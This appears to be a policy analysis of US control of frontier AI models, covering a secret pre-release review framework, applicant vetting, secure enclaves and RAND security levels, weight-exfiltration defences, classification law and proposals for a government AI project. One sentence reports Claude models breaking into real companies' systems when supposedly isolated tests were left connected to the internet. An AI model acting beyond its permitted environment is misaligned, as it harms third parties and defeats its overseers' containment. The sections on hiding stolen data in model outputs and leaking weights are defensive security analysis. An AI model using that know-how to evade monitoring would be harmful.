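OpenAI made this arrangement before the rules for such releases existed. Section 3(b) of Executive Order 14409 directed officials to design a voluntary framework by August 1. Under the framework, the developer of a model whose hacking ability exceeds the NSA's secret threshold can give the government access for up to 30 days, and can work with officials to choose which trusted partners get early access. Under Section 3(c), none of this authorises a mandatory licence or permit.

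The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the public could wait much longer. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026). In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) objects that nobody has defined when the period starts, what would justify extending it, or what happens when it ends. She wants the model to be free for release then unless officials invoke a specific legal power.

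The White House finished the framework in early August and kept it secret. Only participating companies see the details, and the AI Now Institute says these include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia. The text was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

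De Mooy wrote in August that roughly 100 organisations had access and that the government had published no criteria for choosing them. Her figure probably comes from the June 26 letter, which cleared more than 100 organisations to use Mythos 5. If so, it describes access to one model in June and is weak evidence of how many partners the finished framework has. *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 returns as US clears access* (2026) reports that many of the organisations cleared in June were Fortune 500 companies.

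Little public evidence shows how officials have used the framework since. Anthropic reviews every application for its Specialized tier with the US government, which resembles the order's process for jointly choosing partners. The company does not say whether the framework governs those reviews.

### Is the framework really voluntary?

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the arrangement is voluntary in name only. The government sets secret standards, influences who gets a model early, and told OpenAI when it could release GPT-5.6 to everyone. OpenAI had also just seen the government force Anthropic's models offline. The law firm HSF Kramer warns that the threat of sudden export controls makes it risky for companies not to take part.

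Tillipman expects federal contracts to add pressure. An agency could at first favour bidders whose models have been through the review, and later consider only those bidders. Something similar happened with FedRAMP, the government's security approval for cloud services. It began as guidance, became a practical necessity for vendors and was eventually written into law. Contractors would pass the requirement on to their suppliers, so it could reach AI companies that never sell directly to the government.

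On the other side, Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully require permits without authority from Congress, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. hightechir's *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* considers the possibility that the framework becomes irrelevant because nothing forces companies to join, and Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline.

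The legal point is sound, but courts only block what somebody challenges. OpenAI complied, Anthropic negotiated, and the one customer that sued over the June order dropped its case. The companies also had an incentive to cooperate, since joining early lets them help write the terms and may prevent a stricter law. For the leading American developers, who want federal contracts and fear another letter, the framework is probably close to mandatory. It puts much less pressure on a company that publishes its weights and sells nothing to the government.

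### How a provider checks an applicant

The first step is to establish who is applying. Anthropic asks individuals for a physical identity document and may ask for a live selfie. An outside company, Persona, handles the check, according to Blockport's *Anthropic, OpenAI Limit Access After Models Find Exploits*. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. These checks catch crude impostors but not a spy using a genuine passport.

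A front company can also register an address, so for the Red Team tier Anthropic asks for evidence that takes longer to build. A testing firm can show a recognised accreditation or public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without these must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers and provide evidence of recent work.

Applicants also describe the security work they want the model for. In-house red teams must confirm that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance, though Anthropic can't easily verify this for every test. By default, members may work only on their own organisation's systems. A security firm that wants to serve clients needs separate approval, and Anthropic does not yet approve products that let those clients prompt the model themselves.

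Anthropic normally keeps records of what approved members do so that it can look for misuse. Some organisations are exempt, which protects their secrets but makes misuse harder to spot. Someone who steals a member's account gets approved access without going through any of the checks, so members must use multi-factor login and replace any access keys at least every seven days.

Customers are mostly responsible for checking their own staff. In the two higher tiers, an organisation must attest that it carries out background checks, and it can add only people from the team named in its application. Customers had a similar role under the June 26 letter, which Reddie (2026) quotes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. For example, a Canadian engineer at an approved bank could use Mythos 5 without her own licence.

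A stricter licence might let only people of certain nationalities use the model. The bank would then have to check the nationalities of its staff, block access for those who don't qualify, and perhaps stop their colleagues from sharing the model's output with them. Anthropic could make the bank agree to all this in a contract, but BIS might still hold Anthropic responsible as the exporter.

### Why nationality is hard to check

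Without asking users, a provider can estimate where they are from their internet addresses, and a payment card usually shows the country of the bank that issued it, though people can disguise both. The provider has no comparable way to learn a user's citizenship. For example, a Canadian working in Seattle connects from the same office as her American colleagues and may pay with a card from the same bank.

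The provider therefore has to ask for documents, and the usual ones may not show whether a user is a foreign person under the EAR. Anthropic accepts driver's licences as proof of identity, but they generally don't prove citizenship. An Indian passport does, yet its holder isn't a foreign person if she also has a green card. With business accounts, the provider may see only the customer's software, which could be passing on questions from thousands of people.

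These difficulties help explain why Anthropic shut everyone out in June. During the shutdown, it changed its privacy policy to say it may collect citizenship and nationality data. HSF Kramer reads this change as an effort to comply with the order.

Privacy laws also apply to collecting that data. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company needs a legal basis for processing personal data and should collect no more than it needs. An order from a US agency does not by itself count as a "legal obligation" under that regulation, because the obligation has to come from EU or member-state law. The regulation gives extra protection to face scans used to identify people, and Illinois requires written consent for them. A database of passports and nationalities would also attract the foreign intelligence services that the check is meant to keep out.

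Discrimination law makes it risky to be stricter than the export rules require. US employers generally may not refuse to hire citizens, refugees or many green-card holders because of their citizenship status unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. The EAR treats permanent residents and refugees like citizens, so a company that reserved AI jobs for citizens as a precaution could break that law. California also bars businesses from discriminating against customers because of citizenship or immigration status. An AI company would have a much better defence if a federal order required it to exclude foreigners than if it had chosen to.

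### How many people would a check get wrong?

Suppose 1,000,000 people apply to use a model and 1,000 of them are hostile. The provider's check catches 95 percent of the hostile applicants and wrongly refuses 2 percent of the others.

| | Hostile applicants | Honest applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 950 | 19,980 |
| Admitted | 50 | 979,020 |

The check stops 950 of the 1,000 hostile applicants, but it also turns away 19,980 honest ones, so only about one in 22 of those refused is hostile. Honest applicants are so numerous that even a small error rate affects many of them.

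An appeal would help honest applicants but weaken security somewhat. If reviewers cleared 90 percent of the honest people who had been refused, 1,998 would still be shut out. If they also cleared 10 percent of the hostile people who had been refused, another 95 would get in, for a total of 145. At an hour per case, the 20,930 reviews would take about ten people a full year.

Hostile applicants can also reapply, which Anthropic allows after seven days. If each attempt had an independent 5 percent chance of success, someone who applied 14 times over three months would have about an even chance of getting in. Real attempts wouldn't be independent, because a provider could recognise a returning applicant and the applicant could learn from each refusal. A foreign intelligence service might do better to recruit an employee at an organisation that already has access.

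Whether 50 admissions are tolerable depends on what those people can do. If the model still has working safeguards and the provider watches for misuse, most of them may achieve little before losing their accounts. But even one admission could be too many if that person can freely use the model to write exploits.

Careful checks are more practical for a small group. With 200 applicants and the same error rates, the provider would wrongly refuse about four, and its staff could examine every case by hand. They could not do that for everyone who uses a public model, so there the provider has to rely mainly on the model's safeguards.

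## What would it take to hold a model in a secure enclave?

A government that could not accept even a few hostile users might want the strongest models kept in a secure enclave. The term can mean a secure facility, a guarded building where vetted staff work on a network cut off from outside systems. It can also mean a hardware enclave, a protected part of a chip that keeps data encrypted and hidden even from the machine's operator.

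The strictest designs use both a secure facility and a hardware enclave. The facility keeps outsiders away from the weights, but its operator still has to trust some of the people inside. The enclave protects the weights from many of those people, including the data centre's own administrators, but may not withstand a physical attack on the chip. Neither one stops an approved user from misusing the model's answers.

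### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) provides the usual scale for protecting weights. RAND, an American research organisation, interviewed about 30 experts for the report, which lists 38 ways to steal weights and defines five security levels by the attackers a system could probably withstand. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Some of the measures it adds |
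|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access controls, basic staff training |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights stored only on servers, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees | Fewer people with access, software that lets staff use the weights without copying them |
| 4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, encrypted processing, four independent layers of security |
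| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers of security |

RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet reach Level 5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. Its experts mostly agreed about the first two levels but not about the top two, so the upper levels are informed guesses about what would work. Some experts thought the Level 3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Some wanted to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people at most, which others considered unnecessary or impractical.

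### Building the facility

The most detailed public plan for Level 5 comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025 that includes security staff from AI companies, government specialists and data centre operators. Its draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), assumes an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The draft concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings and chips.

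The rules for the site follow those for rooms where US officials handle secret intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken barrier, with no windows unless a safety code requires them. People enter through two interlocking doors, so that nobody can slip in behind an employee. Shielding keeps radio signals inside, and dedicated power equipment stops outsiders from learning about the computing by measuring the electricity supply. Nobody may bring in a wireless device. A company can connect an office in another city if that office meets the same standard.

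The network has two parts. Most research happens in the outer part, which has no connection to the internet. The inner part holds the weights and the machines that need direct access to them. It runs only code that someone has tested and approved with a digital signature, so researchers can't experiment freely on the inner machines. New training data first goes to a separate staging area for screening, because it could contain material designed to sabotage the model. Thiergart and colleagues admit that current screening methods would not stop a sophisticated attacker.

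People may wrongly believe that a network is isolated. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude models had broken into real companies' systems after a configuration mistake left supposedly isolated tests connected to the internet.

The draft sorts staff into five levels of vetting. Only people at the highest level may enter the secure area without an escort, and at least two of them must be present at all times. Sensitive operations on the weights also need two people's approval. These rules make it much harder for one bribed employee to steal a model, though two employees could still do it together. Private companies can't investigate their staff as thoroughly as a government can, and the task force has not decided whether company vetting would be good enough for Level 5.

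Inspectors test a sample of new AI chips to confirm that the security features work, and examine critical hardware with methods such as X-rays, before use and periodically afterwards. RAND also recommends hiring skilled teams to try to steal the weights. Under the draft, the company's own security chief or site manager approves the building. A government relying on the facility would presumably want its own inspectors to approve it.

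### How quickly could the weights leave?

An isolated facility still has to let answers out, or nobody outside could use the model. But it can limit how fast data leaves, because the weights are much larger than the answers. Thiergart and colleagues would enforce this limit in hardware, so it holds even if attackers take over the software.

A model with 2 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would have 2 terabytes of weights, or 16 trillion bits. Copying them over a 100-megabit-per-second link would take about 44 hours. At 1 megabit per second it would take about 185 days, which gives the operator much more time to notice the copying.

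The table compares this protection with the number of people the link could serve if each person received 50 tokens of text per second, at four bytes per token, and answers could fill the whole link.

| Limit on outgoing data | People it could serve at once | Time to copy 2 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 gigabits per second | 1,000,000 | 2.8 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 62,500 | 44 hours |
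| 1 megabit per second | 625 | 185 days |
| 5 kilobits per second | 3 | About 100 years |

A tight limit on output would suit an intelligence agency or a research team but not a popular chatbot. This may explain some of the "heated debate" RAND found among its experts. Some called such limits extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate users. An operator can get more use out of a tight limit by keeping the model's working notes inside the enclave and sending out only the final answer. The operator should also account for compression, which could shrink the weights and shorten the time needed to copy them out.

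A service with a million users at once needs another defence. One option is to rerun some of the prompts on a trusted machine and check whether the model would have given the answers the service sent, because an attacker could hide stolen data in altered answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends combining these checks with a rule that the server may send a message only in reply to a request.

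*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) tested a check of this kind on four models. The check quickly caught every simulated attacker who did not know the random numbers the server used to choose tokens. Some who did know them went unnoticed for at least 250 answers, but only by hiding a few hundredths of a bit in each token. At 0.03 bits per token, copying the 2-terabyte model over the 1-megabit link would take more than 500 years.

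These defences protect small secrets much less well. At 1 megabit per second, a megabyte of code or research notes could leave in eight seconds. Electronic equipment can also leak a little data through physical signals, without a network connection. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, which considers how inspectors could monitor somebody else's data centre, finds that tolerating leaks of a few kilobits per second would make defences against them much cheaper. At that rate, it would take about a century to leak the weights but under a second to leak an encryption key.

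A company's research methods are even harder to contain. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a person can pass on some of them in a short conversation. A facility that guards the weights perfectly could therefore still lose the knowledge a rival needs to train a similar model.

### What hardware enclaves add

A computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model, but with a hardware enclave this happens only inside the chip:

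1. The chip sends the owner of the weights a signed report that identifies the chip and the software it is running.
2. The owner checks the report and, if everything is in order, sends the decryption key.
3. The chip decrypts the weights in protected memory and runs the model.
4. The chip encrypts data again before the rest of the computer can read it.

A secure enclave would be especially useful when a customer, such as a foreign bank, runs the model in its own data centre. The bank's administrators could keep the machines running without being able to read the weights. RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported the approach, though it was not ready for production use in 2024.

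Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in March 2026. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the protection partly depends on a separate processor in the same computer, so a flaw in that processor could expose the weights. Manufacturers of commercial AI chips generally don't promise protection against physical attacks. That is a serious gap if the owner doesn't trust the customer, because the customer has the chip in its building. Current chips also can't always stop someone from combining permitted operations to extract data.

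A company can't fix most of these problems itself. Chips take years to design, so it has to persuade manufacturers to add the features long before it needs them. Until then, it has to rely on guards and a locked building for the protection the chips don't provide.

### Running a model and training one

Securing a finished model is much easier than training a new one securely. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) says companies could now use proven technology to build Level 5 facilities for running trained models. RAND's 2024 conclusion was about AI development as a whole, whereas the new design covers only that task. Its facilities run fixed software, have few connections and use data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. RAND recommends these facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, but not for general use.

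Running a model takes far fewer chips and far less power than training one. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 25 of them could just hold the 2-terabyte model, and 32 would leave some memory for running it. Those 32 chips draw about 22 kilowatts. The 50,000 H100s in the training run described earlier would draw about 35 megawatts, more than 1,500 times as much, before counting cooling and other equipment.

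This comparison is for one copy of the model, but a facility that served a whole government, or ran thousands of AI agents doing research, would need many. Brookings, a Washington think tank, notes that training used to dominate spending on AI computing, but running models and continuing research seem to account for a growing share. Some facilities for running models could therefore become as large as training sites.

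Training also needs more people and more freedom to experiment. Researchers constantly change their code and investigate runs that go wrong, and each change on the inner network would need testing and a signature. The Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank, adds that security monitoring designed for ordinary offices may not cope with the volume of data in an AI data centre. Stopping the machines to investigate an alarm also wastes expensive computing time.

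The limit on outgoing data would make it very difficult to split training between sites. If each parameter's update took two bytes, one full set of updates for the 2-trillion-parameter model would fill 4 terabytes and take about a year to send at 1 megabit per second. Thiergart and colleagues would require staff to carry larger amounts of data on encrypted drives. They suggest that sites might exchange updates this way once a day, but call the idea speculative. A company would probably need a single site with enough power for all the chips in its main training run.

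It would also have to plan for security early. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* warns that the data centres now being built are not on track to resist the most capable states, and that adding protection later costs more and is sometimes impossible. The US government's standards are still at an early stage, and NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a first draft from the federal standards agency, offers only basic recommendations.

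### Where the laboratories stand

In *Security*, a May 2025 talk, a leader of the SL5 Task Force said that researchers at AI laboratories still sometimes had model weights on their laptops. RAND's Level 2 already rules this out. She expected the practice to become rarer.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that once models can help experts develop new biological weapons or can automate AI research, the whole industry will probably need security roughly equal to Level 4. Anthropic does not commit to following this recommendation unilaterally, because it fears falling behind less careful competitors.

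According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) now sets its own "Level 2+" for models that people could misuse, adding protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals to RAND's Level 2. iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* reported that an earlier revision called for Level 4 for models that could fully automate the work of any of Google's AI research teams. These documents set out what the companies think they should do, which is weaker evidence than an outside inspection of what they have done.

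Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* contains the best public evidence of progress towards isolation. In May 2026 the company doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built a prototype of its main research systems under extreme security rules and used it for real work to measure the loss of productivity, though it had not concentrated on physical security. It also had a prototype that checks whether answers come from a particular set of weights. Anthropic plans to run finished models in isolated environments soon, which fits RAND's view that this is the easier job.

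Anthropic thinks its models might be able to automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. The task force designed its standard largely for a laboratory approaching that point, but hopes only to make Level 5 possible by 2028 or 2029. IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposed a national programme to reach Level 5, and something like it would probably be needed to close the gap.

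### Models on classified networks

US agencies already run commercial models on isolated networks. In May 2024, after 18 months of work, Microsoft made OpenAI's GPT-4 available to intelligence agencies on a cloud with no internet connection. The model could read files that analysts gave it but did not learn from them. Within a week, OpenAI released a newer model, GPT-4o, to the public.

In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for scientists there and at the Livermore and Sandia laboratories. Venado has about 2,560 Nvidia chips of the same generation as the H100. That is plenty to run a frontier model, but Venado would need about three years to complete the training run that took 50,000 chips 58 days.

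Replacing a model can take months. The Pentagon was using Claude for classified work when it declared Anthropic a supply chain risk in March 2026. Six months later, it was still moving to other companies' models, although *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described the move as fast-tracked. Some of that time may have gone to contracts and adapting software, which would also slow a switch on an ordinary network.

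Even unclassified military systems add delay. In June, OpenAI expected ChatGPT to reach the Pentagon's AI portal in early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*). It arrived on August 31 after months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). An isolated facility would face similar delays with each new model unless inspectors found a quicker way to approve updates. A lag of several months could be a serious weakness for an agency defending its networks against attackers with newer models.

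There is much less public information about cost. In 2025 the Pentagon gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The Intercept later sued for records of the military's dealings with the four companies, and *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes a close working relationship. But the contracts were for developing military uses of AI, so their value is a poor guide to the price of a secure facility.

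Putting a model on a classified network also does not bring it up to Level 5. Thiergart and colleagues treat the Pentagon's cloud standard for secret data as a starting point and add many requirements. Agencies also isolate models largely to protect their own information. In *Securing Intelligence*, an MIT Lincoln Laboratory report, Viggh and Tsagaratos (2026) argue for isolated AI systems because of worries about the security and privacy of data that users give to models in the cloud.

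Keeping one copy of a model in an enclave does not protect copies of the same weights elsewhere. A thief who can't get into a military network can try the commercial data centre that serves the model to the public. A government that wanted an enclave to prevent theft of the weights would also have to secure every other copy to the same standard or require the company to delete it.

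## What would change if frontier models became classified secrets?

The June order targeted only foreigners, although Anthropic responded by shutting off both models for everyone. Classification would deliberately bar most Americans from using a model, and no company could sell a classified model to the public. But existing secrecy laws mostly don't cover a commercial model trained with private money, so the government would need either a new law or control of the model itself.

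### What the government can already make secret

Ordinary classification, under Executive Order 13526, covers scientific and technological matters related to national security, a category that would fit a frontier model well. But the order doesn't apply to weights that a laboratory made for itself. A version that a contractor tuned on secret intelligence files would probably be covered, because the contractor made it for the government and models can memorise parts of their training data.

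Installing a copy on a classified network doesn't make the model a secret. In May 2025, a company representative carried the weights of OpenAI's o3 model into Los Alamos National Laboratory in locked metal briefcases, accompanied by armed guards. The public could still use o3 in ChatGPT.

The Atomic Energy Act is stricter. It protects "Restricted Data", which covers the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of nuclear material, and the use of that material to generate energy. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because it is classified from the moment someone creates it, even if that person has never seen a government document. Zhang and Henderson's *AI “Born Secret”?* gives the example of John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976. The government classified his work even though he had used only public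 information.

Zhang and Henderson think a model that explained how to build a nuclear bomb might well be communicating Restricted Data, even if every fact came from a public source. If the model were closed, perhaps only its answers would be secret, because the provider can filter them. An open-weight model might itself be born secret if people could extract the nuclear information from its weights.

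In practice, officials have some choice. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Privately generated restricted data*, the Secretary of Energy or the deputy must personally decide, in writing, to classify private work, and the department must publish a notice. Foreign intelligence services would learn from even a vague notice about a famous model that it was worth stealing. The Atomic Energy Act also does not cover a model that is dangerous only because it can hack.

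Another law, the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, covers patent applications, including those that private inventors own outright. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy*, some secrecy orders only prohibit exports, while the strictest ban all disclosure and require secure storage. At the end of fiscal year 2024, 6,471 orders were in force. In fiscal 2017 the government issued 132 new orders, including 39 on private inventors, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2017). A laboratory can avoid such an order by not applying for a patent. Many already keep their best methods secret for commercial reasons, and patent applications do not include a model's parameters.

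| Item | Could the government make it secret under these laws? |
|---|---|
| Weights of a commercial model trained with private money | Probably not, unless people can extract nuclear weapons data from them |
| A version tuned on secret files under a government contract | Yes, by ordinary classification |
| A commercial model's answer on how to build a hydrogen bomb | Probably, as Restricted Data |
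| A commercial model's answer on how to attack a power grid | Probably not |
| A new training method in a patent application | Yes, by a secrecy order |
| The same method, kept as a trade secret | No, unless the government owns or controls it |

The President also has powers under the Defense Production Act of 1950, which President Biden used in 2023 to make developers report safety tests. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that the Act would not be enough to classify AI research, because Congress wrote it to secure supplies for national defence, not to restrict access to them. They think Congress would have to grant that power explicitly.

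A new agency might also be too slow. Under ordinary procedures, a major rule can go through two White House reviews of up to 90 days each and a 60-day public comment period, for a total of up to 240 days in addition to drafting time. Congress could waive these steps, and exceptions for military matters might apply even if it didn't.

Restricted Data is the obvious model for a new law. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, cites it as a precedent for restricting research on AI algorithms and hardware, and calls for a regulator that can decide everyday cases. But the information such a law should cover would be hard to define. In 1946 few people outside the government's programme knew how to design an atomic bomb, whereas a law covering all data on the design of frontier models would apply to university courses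 and thousands of published papers.

### The hydrogen bomb article

In February 1979 Howard Morland, a freelance writer, finished an article for *The Progressive*, a political magazine, on how a hydrogen bomb works. He had assembled it from interviews and public sources. An editor sent the article to the Department of Energy for fact-checking. Officials decided that it contained Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite it. When the magazine refused, the government sued.

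Judge Robert Warren blocked publication on March 9 and issued a longer-lasting injunction on March 26. In his opinion for the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin, *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), he accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and skilled scientists. But he found that it contained vital concepts missing from the public literature and could help a medium-sized country get a bomb sooner. He also reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would be a serious mistake but one a later court could correct, while wrongly allowing publication could contribute to a nuclear war.

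The magazine then discovered that two government reports had been on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library for years, after officials had declassified them by mistake. One contained all three of the article's key concepts. In June the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin still refused to lift the injunction. Warren held that the mistake had not put the reports in the public domain, and he could not tell whether foreign agents had read them.

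Other newspapers published the information anyway, the government dropped its case, and the article appeared in November, according to Middle Tennessee State University's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. The ban had lasted six months and nineteen days, according to *The H-Bomb Case*. Because the case ended there, no higher court decided whether the government can treat private work as born secret.

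The government's theory in the case would be easy to apply to AI, because models constantly combine scattered public facts. Warren also wrote that he would have stopped the article even without the Atomic Energy Act, because it was likely to cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm. But such harm would be harder to prove for a paper on training methods than for the design of a hydrogen bomb.

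The case is a better guide to keeping methods secret than to keeping weights secret. Like Morland's three concepts, a training method can be short enough to print in a newspaper, and other people can work it out independently. Nobody could reconstruct trillions of weights from a few hints, so an injunction might work if a court issued it before anyone published the file, but not after people had downloaded copies.

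### Proposals for a government project

The government could avoid many of these legal problems by running frontier development itself, because it can classify what it owns. "Situational Awareness", an essay by former OpenAI researcher Aschenbrenner (2024), is the best-known early argument that this will happen. He expected companies to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with broad human-level abilities, and then use it to speed up AI research until they reached superintelligence, or AI that far exceeds human abilities. He thought superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military and economic advantage, and that no start-up could handle it.

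Aschenbrenner predicted some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, in which a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quotes his warning that without stronger barriers, American labs would leak key breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months.

*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* objects that electricity was also powerful and essential to war, yet never led to a Manhattan Project. One reader replies that AI is unusually vulnerable to theft, because a thief can take much of its value by copying the weights and key methods. That is a good reason to guard the weights and methods closely, but a government can help companies do so without taking over their research.

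In May 2026, *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach) checked the forecasts in Aschenbrenner's essay. Most of the technical forecasts were right or on track, but most of the political ones were not. The laboratories had not merged, Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, and the government had not used the Defense Production Act to start a project. Some of the deadlines have not yet passed.

Officials have mostly used the Manhattan Project's name for something milder than the original. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, did recommend a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) recounts that Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. But CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* describes the calls that Wright echoed that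 July as calls to organise public and private talent around AI infrastructure. Doing so would not require moving anyone to a secret site.

By June 2026, some US politicians appeared interested in more direct control. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentioned "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence, and President Trump was interested in public ownership stakes in leading laboratories. The article still predicts that the companies will stay private and become more like defence contractors, with security clearances, classified projects and government priority in a crisis. It describes a full takeover as likely only after a crisis or if milder measures fail.

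Some people want public ownership for nearly the opposite reason. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, objects to leaving such a dangerous technology to oligarchs. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* proposes that, if the companies fail financially, the government turn them into national laboratories under democratic control. Heavy secrecy would make democratic control difficult.

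### Would a secret project protect the technology?

The main argument for a government project is security. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) asserts that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI lab. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites RAND's finding that companies may be unable to stop well-resourced thieves without government help.

Secrecy can sometimes slow a rival down a lot. Mark and Scher write that physicists in the United States withheld a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists got the measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of.

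But only a few people had to keep quiet about graphite. AI's experts, inventions and investment are mostly in private companies, as Poneman (2024) points out in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, and more than a billion people use the results. The Manhattan Project built a closed town at Los Alamos, where it separated working groups and monitored communications, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, but Soviet spies still got the bomb's design out.

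Supporters might reply that the government could classify only the newest models and methods and let companies keep selling weaker models. This is much more realistic than classifying today's chatbots, but it would stop companies from selling their best work to the public.

Staffing would be another difficulty. US security clearances normally go only to citizens, while American laboratories employ many foreign researchers. The Manhattan Project relied on émigrés such as the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard. The government could make exceptions, and Aschenbrenner's core team would need only a few hundred people. But many of the best candidates could still be ineligible or unwilling to work in a closed facility. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says research is still needed on how much secure-facility rules slow government projects.

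### Testing, publication and dissent

A classified project could give its safety testers information that companies lack, such as secret intelligence about cyberattacks or details of nuclear weapons. But far fewer people could check the results. In June, Katie Moussouris read Amazon's jailbreak report and publicly disputed the government's response to it. If the report had been classified, she would have needed a clearance to read it and could not have discussed it in public.

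The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should not have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs solely because they trust an institution. The government could give some outside testers security clearances and publish summaries of their work. That would help, but officials would still choose the testers and decide what the summaries leave out.

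Publishing safety research would also become harder. The government could exempt this research from classification, which would let other laboratories, including Chinese ones, make their models safer. But some safety papers reveal how a model works or how to attack it, so a reviewer would have to decide what to release. Researchers might wait months for an answer.

An employee who thinks a company is hiding a danger can now go to the press, at the risk of being fired or sued. In a classified project, going to the press could be a crime. The employee could instead complain to an inspector general or a congressional intelligence committee, but the public might never hear of it. Mark and Scher explain that even leaks often don't lead to a public trial, because a trial could reveal more secrets. According to Common Dreams, wartime secrecy suppressed atomic scientists' dissent over the military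 use of nuclear energy.

Congress might learn more from a government project than it does from private companies, because cleared committees could demand weights, test results and budgets. But committee members could not explain most of what they learned to voters or outside experts.

The White House's secret framework for reviewing models has already caused similar disputes. Officials would not even disclose who had seen it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that lawmakers attacked the administration's "ad-hoc" strategy. By September, federal agencies faced a lawsuit over undisclosed details of their model testing, according to *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026).

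A coalition from the left and right has asked the White House to publish the secret AI review framework. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that secrecy favours the big companies that have read the framework, while open-source developers were largely left out. A fully classified project would give critics even less to examine.

The government could adopt parts of nuclear regulation without its secrecy. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes published hazard levels for AI, each with required safeguards, and independent examiners who would work inside the companies. This alone would not stop a determined spy, but outsiders would know the rules.

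### Who would be in control?

Private development already gives a few people a lot of power. Gibbons compares the heads of leading AI companies, who decide whether to release powerful models, with the US President, who alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. OpenAI itself writes in *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* that democratic governments must ultimately determine the rules and safeguards.

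A single government project would put the most capable models under one chain of command, with the President at the top. A president does answer to voters, Congress and the courts, while a chief executive answers mostly to a board and investors. But voters and courts can't do much about decisions they don't know about. Competition is another check. In June, Anthropic could test its rivals' models and show that they found the same vulnerabilities. With one secret project, there might be no comparable model to test, and no one outside government who could run the tests.

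Supporters also hope that one project would keep the United States ahead of China by combining the companies' chips and staff. It might let researchers slow down and fix safety problems, since they would no longer be racing other American companies. The Cairo Review warns that China might see American laboratories as part of a national security project and bring its own under closer state control. Both countries could then feel less secure and race harder.

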